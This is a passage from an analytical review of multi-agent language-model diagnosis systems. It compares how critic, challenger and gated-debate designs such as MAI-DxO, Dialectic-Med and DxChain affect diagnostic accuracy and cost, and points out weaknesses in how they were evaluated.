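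When all five runs make the same error, agreement can't reveal it and a majority vote can't correct it. These errors were more common on VivaBench, a set of 990 cases from published reports in ten groups of medical specialties. The physician agent, now running on Qwen-3.5, was right in about 72% of the cases. Agreement had an AUC of only 0.719, and the best threshold kept 32.0% of the cases, with 89.9% accuracy on those kept.

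Physicians reviewed ten VivaBench cases in which the agent had been consistent but was marked wrong. In some, the agent had reasonably named the immediate emergency, while the reference diagnosis depended on later investigations. Others were real mistakes. For example, the agent diagnosed multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that can raise blood calcium, in a patient whose high calcium was caused by overactive parathyroid glands. A critic might be most useful for this kind of error, since it could prompt the agent to consider other causes of high calcium, but Zhang and colleagues tested their critic only on the 551 hospital cases.

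### The challenger on Microsoft's panel

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a sceptic into every step of the investigation. Their system, Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them.
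- Dr. Challenger acts as devil's advocate, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks the panel's work for consistency and valid test names.

The panel decides together whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. The 304 cases come from a series of difficult teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel first sees two or three sentences about the patient. A separate agent has the full case and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. If the published case lacks a result, this agent invents a plausible one.

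The next table compares the panel with OpenAI's o3, the model it ran on. The costs are estimated US prices for visits and tests.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels, then a final panel | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget, the panel diagnosed about ten more cases than o3 alone, but this gain was not statistically significant. The panel also cut the cost by 40%, a statistically significant reduction. Several panels combined were significantly more accurate than o3 alone. However, Nori and colleagues did not similarly combine several runs of plain o3, so some of that gain may come from making more attempts.

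Twenty-one general physicians also tried the 56 most recent cases. They were right 19.9% of the time at an average cost of $2,963, while the panel without a budget was right in 83.9% of the same cases. The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage because they could not use the search engines, textbooks or specialist advice they would normally use for such cases.

Nori and colleagues compared five versions of the panel, but none removes only Dr. Challenger, so its separate contribution is unknown. They also read a number of cases in which the panel and plain o3 disagreed, and found that the panel looked for evidence against its first idea more often than o3 did. They credit this to both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger.

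The main example is a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 followed up a possible toxic reaction to antibiotics with a brain scan and other tests, for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But Dr. Hypothesis suggested a poison from inside the hospital, so even this case is no evidence that the devil's advocate helps.

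### Newer models and outside tests

Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* in October 2026. The system scored 83.2% on the 304 journal cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, and physicians with access to reference works scored 36.1%. Physicians without reference works scored about 22%, according to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*, so part of the original gap arose because physicians weren't allowed to look things up.

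The study also included 325 emergency cases from the same Boston hospital as Zhang's. Inc. Russia gives results for several models with and without the panel.

| Model and cases | Plain prompt | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, journal cases | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5, journal cases | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5, journal cases | 72% | almost 87% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |

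On the journal cases, the panel helped even a model from April 2026. Oddly, though, GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 with the plain prompt. Perhaps that prompt suits GPT-5.5 badly, in which case some of the 15-point gain comes from better instructions rather than from disagreement among roles. All these comparisons also compare the whole panel with a plain prompt, so they can't isolate the challenger's effect.

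On the emergency cases, the panel made no clear difference to accuracy or cost. Zhang's critic also didn't improve accuracy, which was already high, with patients from that hospital. Errors in the reference diagnoses may hide small effects in both studies. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records in Microsoft's emergency collection corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses. The collection also includes only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, so it doesn't represent everyone who comes to an emergency department.

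The panel has done less well when other researchers have evaluated it. *GraphDx* (2026), which presents a competing system, used MAI-DxO as a baseline. On cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the panel scored 8.05 with DeepSeek-V3, better than a plain model, but only 5.38 with the smaller Llama-3.3. On MIMIC-IV records, its scores were low and erratic, and with DeepSeek-V3 its tests cost $1,497, compared with $340 for GraphDx. The paper suggests that real clinical notes confuse the debate among the roles, but this is a guess. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's system than their own. Still, the Llama result casts doubt on how well the panel works with weaker models, which Nori and colleagues had found to gain the most.

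### Objections that a test can settle

The sample transcript that Nori and colleagues published shows what a challenger can do when more evidence is available. A 63-year-old woman is short of breath, and scans show abnormal tissue around her kidneys and aorta. The panel's leading diagnosis is IgG4-related disease, in which the immune system inflames and scars several organs. Dr. Challenger says that bone involvement would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain white blood cells, but agrees that a quick, cheap blood test for IgG4 should come first. The result is normal. The panel moves Erdheim-Chester to the top of its list and orders a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. Nobody has to judge which doctor argued better. (The agent that holds the case had invented the IgG4 result, so the example illustrates the procedure but is weak evidence that it works.)

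As an invented example, suppose that 80% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia and 20% have a blood clot in the lung. For each patient, the physician proposes pneumonia and the critic objects that it could be a clot. A judge that can't order a test does best by ignoring the objection, which makes it right in 80 cases out of 100. If the judge always accepts the objection, it is right in only 20.

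Now suppose the physician can order a scan that is positive in 90% of patients with a clot and 5% of those with pneumonia. If 20 of 100 patients have a clot and 80 have pneumonia, the scan is positive for 18 of the 20 and 4 of the 80. A physician that follows the result is right in 18 + 76 = 94 cases. The critic helps by naming a disease worth testing for, even though its objection is wrong for most patients.

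A poor objection also does less damage. If only 1% of these patients have a clot, scanning 1,000 of them would give positive results for 9 with a clot and about 50 with pneumonia. Pneumonia is still much more likely after a positive scan, so a physician that weighs the evidence properly keeps its correct diagnosis, although the scan was unnecessary.

Zhang's physician agent could look up any test result in the record before it consulted the critic. This may be why the criticism added so little, since suggesting a test helps only if the agent hasn't already ordered it. Counting the tests the agent ordered after each consultation would show whether the critic had prompted any useful ones.

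*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) tested an agent that diagnoses problems by asking questions, with and without a critic that challenges its leading explanation. On 100 cases, the agent scored 79.2 with the critic and 74.0 without it. The paper also gives the score the system would have reached by always choosing the best explanation it had considered, which fell from 89.2 to 85.5 without the critic. So about 3.7 of the 5.2 points lost came from good explanations that the system no longer found, and 1.5 from worse choices among those it had. This critic seems to have helped mainly by widening the search. In a debate over a fixed case file, a critic can do that only by naming another disease. The gain may not be reliable, though, because the test had only 100 cases.

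Adding a critic to these systems may lead to unnecessary testing. In *CDPR* (2026), a single model trained to choose its own tests was more accurate than groups of deliberating agents. The groups reviewed the case again in every round and tended to order more tests to confirm their existing conclusions, which raised the cost. MAI-DxO spent less than plain o3 despite its challenger, perhaps because Dr. Stewardship vetoed wasteful tests. To find out what each role contributes, Microsoft would have to run the panel without the challenger, without Dr. Stewardship and without both.

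## Diagnostic debate systems that report gains

Discussion among agents had already succeeded on the 302 rare-disease cases on which Almasoud's forced critic did so badly. *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* used these cases to test Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), a system modelled on the meetings where hospital specialists discuss a patient. In MAC, doctor agents discuss the case while a supervisor agent coordinates them. The best version had four doctors and a supervisor and ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model.

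*A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports that MAC's most likely diagnosis was correct in 34.11% of cases (about 103 patients) when it had only the information from a first consultation. GPT-4 alone was correct in 19.65% (about 59 patients) and GPT-3.5 in 16.23%. MAC's accuracy rose above 50% in follow-up consultations, when the agents had complete information. MAC also suggested better tests than the single models did, and *CPS-Net (Collaborating Physicians in Silico Network)* reports a helpfulness of 78.26% for those tests in the first consultation.

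MAC also outperformed self-consistency (majority voting) and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. But MAC produced more output tokens than either, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

GPT-4's low starting accuracy made a gain easier. By the accounting identity, a discussion that starts at 19.65% accuracy can break even by correcting wrong diagnoses at only a quarter of the rate at which it subverts right ones. The rise to 34.11% is consistent with correcting 18% of the wrong diagnoses and subverting no right ones, or with correcting 25% and subverting three in ten.

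In Almasoud's study, a single agent using the newer GPT-5.1 scored 48.5% on the same cases, well above the whole GPT-4 team, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because he gave half marks for near misses. Using specialists and a chairman, the arrangement most like MAC, added only 1.3 points. Newer models may now provide, without discussion, most of the improvement that the GPT-4 team gained from it.

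*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* reports an even lower initial accuracy. Groups of agents discussed 16 cases, nearly all of them published reports chosen because a cognitive bias had affected the diagnosis. The first agent was wrong in all 80 runs of each group. After discussion, the best group was right in 61 of 80 runs (76%), while people improved from 27% to 48% on the same cases. The correction rate is impressive, but because every initial diagnosis was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the agents would have kept a correct one.

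### A critic that has to point at the image

In Almasoud's debate, the critic needed only a plausible paragraph. Lu and Su (2026), in *Dialectic-Med*, built a critic that has to connect its objection to part of a medical image. One round works as follows:

1. The proposer looks at the whole image and names a diagnosis.
2. The critic describes a visible feature that would contradict the diagnosis.
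3. PubMedCLIP, a separate model that matches medical images with text, compares this description with every small patch of the image and selects the patches that fit best.
4. The critic writes an objection based on those patches.
5. A judge assesses the objection, and the proposer revises its diagnosis or defends it.

The debate lasts at most three rounds. In the published example, hazy shadowing on a chest X-ray leads the proposer to diagnose pneumonia and to describe patches of infection that aren't there. The critic looks for signs of lost lung volume, and PubMedCLIP highlights the left side of the diaphragm, which sits too high. The critic objects that this indicates lost volume, not infection, and the proposer changes its diagnosis to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

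The critic's prompt comes close to forced scepticism, since its only goal is to falsify the diagnosis. But software can discard the objection. It turns the match between the description and each patch into a weight:

weight of patch i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ/τ) over all patches)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between patch i and the description, and τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the best matches. The strength of the objection is the average weight of the selected patches. If this strength falls below 0.3, the debate ends and the diagnosis is kept.

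This score has a weakness that Lu and Su don't discuss. The weights always add up to 1, so they measure how much better one patch fits than the others, not whether any patch fits well. If τ is 0.2 and an image has three patches with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the best patch gets a weight of 0.79. If the similarities are instead 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, no patch matches the description well, but the best one still gets 0.79. A critic looking for a feature that the image lacks could therefore get a high score.

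Lu and Su tested the system with six underlying models on questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD), microscope images of tissue (PathVQA) and chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR-VQA). The baseline was each model reasoning step by step on its own. The table shows accuracy for four of the six models, with and without debate.

| Model | Tokens per question | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | MIMIC-CXR-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
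| Qwen3-VL-8B | 800 → 2,500 | 62.5 → 70.4 | 58.3 → 64.2 | 52.2 → 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 → 3,800 | 74.3 → 78.2 | 66.6 → 70.1 | 65.0 → 72.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,100 → 4,000 | 75.2 → 79.6 | 67.3 → 71.5 | 66.4 → 74.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,200 → 4,500 | 76.4 → 80.5 | 68.9 → 72.3 | 68.1 → 76.3 |

Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. GPT-5.1, the model used in Almasoud's failed debate, was among those that improved, so it is not generally unable to gain from criticism.

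With GPT-4o on the chest X-rays, the debate also reduced the share of sentences containing invented findings from 18.4% to 10.7%. Three radiologists, who didn't know which system had written which explanation, rated the debate's explanations 4.33 out of 5 for faithfulness to the image, compared with 3.42 for GPT-4o alone.

### Arguing in words alone

Lu and Su then removed parts of the system, again using GPT-4o.

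| Version | MIMIC-CXR-VQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.46% | 78.24% |
| No critic | 67.02% | 72.91% |
| Critic that argues only in words | 63.15% | 69.25% |
| Single agent, according to this test | 60.50% | 66.50% |
| Single agent, according to the main results | 65.03% | 74.28% |

A critic that argued only in words did worse than no critic, by 3.9 points on the chest X-rays and 3.7 on VQA-RAD. Lu and Su explain that such critics invent plausible objections that have no basis in the image. Of these systems, this one comes closest to reproducing the failure Almasoud reported and then fixing it. The gap isn't large compared with the full system's stated uncertainty of about 2.5 points on the chest X-rays, but it is nearly the same on both sets.

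Besides changing the type of evidence, though, the test presumably takes away the system's means of rejecting weak objections, because software calculates the strength of an objection from the patch weights and the test leaves them out. So the critic that argued in words may have done badly because its objections had no link to the image, or because the system counted every one of them.

The two baseline scores for GPT-4o alone also differ, and Lu and Su don't explain why. On the chest X-rays, debating in words raises accuracy by 2.7 points over the 60.50% baseline but lowers it by 1.9 points from the 65.03% baseline. On VQA-RAD, the same debate gains 2.8 points over one baseline and loses 5.0 points against the other. The full system beats both baselines, but its gain on the chest X-rays is 12.0 points over the lower one and 7.4 over the higher one.

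On the chest X-rays, accuracy was 68.40% with a threshold of 0.1, 72.46% with 0.3 and 66.10% with 0.6. A threshold of 0.1 lets weak objections through, and Lu and Su attribute the loss there to a high rate of false rejections. At 0.6, the system behaves much like a single agent. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced accuracy by about four points, a much smaller drop than forced scepticism caused in Almasoud's agents.

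Even at the default threshold, the critic usually objected. Debates lasted 2.6 rounds on average out of a maximum of three, so at least 60% of them must have reached the third round. GPT-4o is right about most of these images by itself, so many correct diagnoses faced repeated objections. The proposer must usually have kept them, or accuracy would have fallen. Its instructions may have helped. Unlike Almasoud's proposer, which had to defend its diagnosis every time, it was told to concede when the visual evidence was strong and to defend its diagnosis when the objection was invalid.

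A correct diagnosis is hard to recover once the proposer abandons it, because the software rejects any revision that closely resembles a diagnosis the critic has already refuted. This keeps the agents from cycling through the same diagnoses, but it also keeps them from returning to the correct one. Lu and Su don't count how often the debate turned a correct first answer into a wrong one.

### Removing entries from a list of diagnoses

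The devil agent in *Thinking Like a Clinician* also has to object, but the debate covers only diagnoses that another agent has marked as doubtful. The system, called DxChain, uses hospital records to list the main reason for the stay and the patient's other conditions.

It first writes a profile that separates the acute problem from long-standing conditions and risk factors. A planner then proposes two or three lines of investigation, predicts what each should find, consults specialist agents and changes course if the record contradicts the prediction. A gatekeeper then labels every diagnosis on the list "Confident", "Ambiguous" or "Incorrect". It removes the incorrect ones and sends the ambiguous ones to the angel and the devil, who argue for two rounds. A judge then keeps, discards or renames each diagnosis.

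The researchers tested DxChain with two small OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano. The patient records came from the same Boston hospital as those in the study of an optional critic. On heart patients, GPT-4.1-mini named the main diagnosis correctly in 74.08% of cases when it answered in one step and in 84.98% with DxChain. On 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal conditions, the figures were 88.92% and 90.67%.

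The next table shows what each stage added on 1,000 of the heart patients, with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Version | Main diagnosis right | Diagnoses listed per patient | Listed diagnoses that match the record | Recorded diagnoses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 74.1% | 6.67 | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| With profile | 75.4% | 11.00 | 44.4% | 34.7% |
| With profile and planner | 86.7% | 17.11 | 40.5% | 49.4% |
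| With gatekeeper and debate too | 86.3% | 13.62 | 48.2% | 46.9% |

The planner produced nearly all of DxChain's 11-point gain on the main diagnosis, so that gain is not evidence that debate works. The gatekeeper and debate together changed the number of correct cases from 867 to 863, which is no evidence of either benefit or harm.

The final stage improved the list of diagnoses. Before it, the list averaged 17.11 diagnoses per patient, and 40.5% of them (about 6.9) matched the record. Afterwards, it averaged 13.62, and 48.2% (about 6.6) matched. By this rough count from the table, the final stage removed a net 3.5 diagnoses per patient, of which only about 0.4 matched the record. It cut about 31% of the diagnoses that didn't match and 5% of those that did.

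A critic this selective would be useful in any diagnosis, but the devil had an easier task than Almasoud's critic. About 60% of the entries on the list were wrong before the gatekeeper and the debate, so an objection to a random entry would have been justified more often than not. The judge also doesn't have to find a replacement for a removed entry, because the rest of the list stays intact.

Some of the improvement may also reflect closer agreement with record-keeping conventions more than better diagnosis. The devil is instructed to challenge symptoms with a known cause, duplicates and untreated minor findings, and the judge must use the standard names from the hospital coding system. If a patient has mild anaemia that the doctors did not treat and the coders did not record, deleting it from the list raises the score even though the patient is still anaemic.

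### What the single agents went without

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) criticises debate research for serious shortcomings in its evaluations, and the studies of diagnostic systems share some of them. None of their reported gains was measured against a single model using the same amount of compute. Lu and Su's debate used three to four times as many tokens as one answer, so the obvious comparison is a vote among three or four answers from the same model. DxChain, which could take up to 20 turns, was compared with a single-step baseline.

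The systems also had tools. Lu and Su's critic used PubMedCLIP, which they had trained further on medical images and captions. Giving a single agent the patches that PubMedCLIP highlights would show how much of the gain depends on debate. For the heart patients, DxChain could look up similar cases in a set of 500 earlier ones. The researchers switched this off for the abdominal patients, and there DxChain's lead over the same model reasoning step by step was only 0.9 points, or about 21 patients in 2,400. The gain may have been smaller partly because the starting accuracy was higher.

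MAC, Dialectic-Med and DxChain were all tested by their own developers. Two of these papers also included comparisons with other teams' multi-agent medical systems, which did poorly. In 12 of 16 comparisons in *Thinking Like a Clinician*, an earlier multi-agent system named the main diagnosis less often than the model alone did. The worst, MDAgents with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 69.1% on the abdominal patients, compared with 88.9% for the model alone. Lu and Su found that two older systems, MedAgent and ReConcile, used 12 to 15 times as many tokens as GPT-4o and were less accurate on all three question sets. Since these figures come from rival teams, they probably understate what the older systems can do. But each older system had also reported gains in its own paper, or at least its successors cite it as an advance, and no outside team has yet tested the new ones.

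Scoring is a smaller concern. For DxChain, software counted a diagnosis as correct if its wording passed a similarity threshold of 0.7 against the recorded diagnosis. This may credit some related but different diseases, though the same rule applied to every method.

### Which differences from the failed debate matter

These gains did not depend on using different models. The main tests of Dialectic-Med and DxChain ran every agent on one model, as Almasoud did. When Lu and Su divided the roles among GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-32B and the medical model LLaVA-Med, accuracy on the chest X-rays was 71.82%, slightly below the 72.46% with GPT-4o in every role. A mixture of equally strong models might do better.

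Evidence that the judge can check is a more plausible explanation for the gains, and Lu and Su came closest to testing this with a critic that argued only in words. The missing filter complicates that test, and so does the published judge prompt, which includes the diagnosis, the objection and the reply but has no place for the image. If the judge receives nothing else, it can't verify the objection, and the benefit must come from the critic and proposer having access to the relevant image patches.

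In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), specialist agents check arguments about a written case by changing a finding and comparing the model's predictions before and after. For example, a model might diagnose myeloma in a patient with high blood calcium. If an agent changes the calcium to normal and the model is just as confident of myeloma, the diagnosis did not depend on the calcium, and a critic can point this out. According to the paper, the resulting explanations contain fewer factual errors than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The check shows which findings the model relies on, but not whether what it has learned about myeloma is correct, because any error would also affect its prediction for the edited case.

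Restricting debate to doubtful diagnoses should help in principle. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 80 have a correct first diagnosis, and a critic makes 20% of correct diagnoses wrong and corrects 30% of wrong ones. Debating every case makes 16 correct diagnoses wrong and corrects 6 others, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If a gatekeeper instead sends only 30 doubtful cases to debate, half of them wrong, the critic loses 3 correct diagnoses and gains an average of 4.5, and accuracy rises to 81.5%. If the gatekeeper picks 30 cases at random, accuracy falls to 77%, so the benefit depends on how well it recognises doubtful cases.

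No diagnostic study has compared a gated debate with an ungated one. *Thinking Like a Clinician* includes no run of DxChain with every diagnosis up for debate, or with the gatekeeper but no debate. In the experiments on checking another model's answers for errors, competitive debaters did better when they skipped the answers on which they already agreed, which supports gating, though for a different task. In diagnosis, agreement between repeated runs could decide which cases are debated. In the 551 hospital cases, the agent was right in 82.4% of those with lower agreement. Limiting a critic to those cases would make its task easier but still demanding, because it would need to correct wrong diagnoses at 4.7 times the rate at which it overturned right ones, compared with 9.6 times for all the cases.

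Given Almasoud's result, the critic's freedom to agree seems to be the difference that matters most, yet neither Dialectic-Med nor DxChain gives its critic that freedom. Both have an agent that must attack, and both limit the damage through a threshold, a gatekeeper, or a proposer that may concede or stand firm. Lu and Su's threshold test comes closest to isolating the effect of such limits, since it changes only how many compulsory objections count. It suggests that a forced critic can be useful if there is a reliable check between its objections and the final answer. Nobody has tested whether these systems would do better still, and with less computation, if the critic could accept a sound diagnosis.
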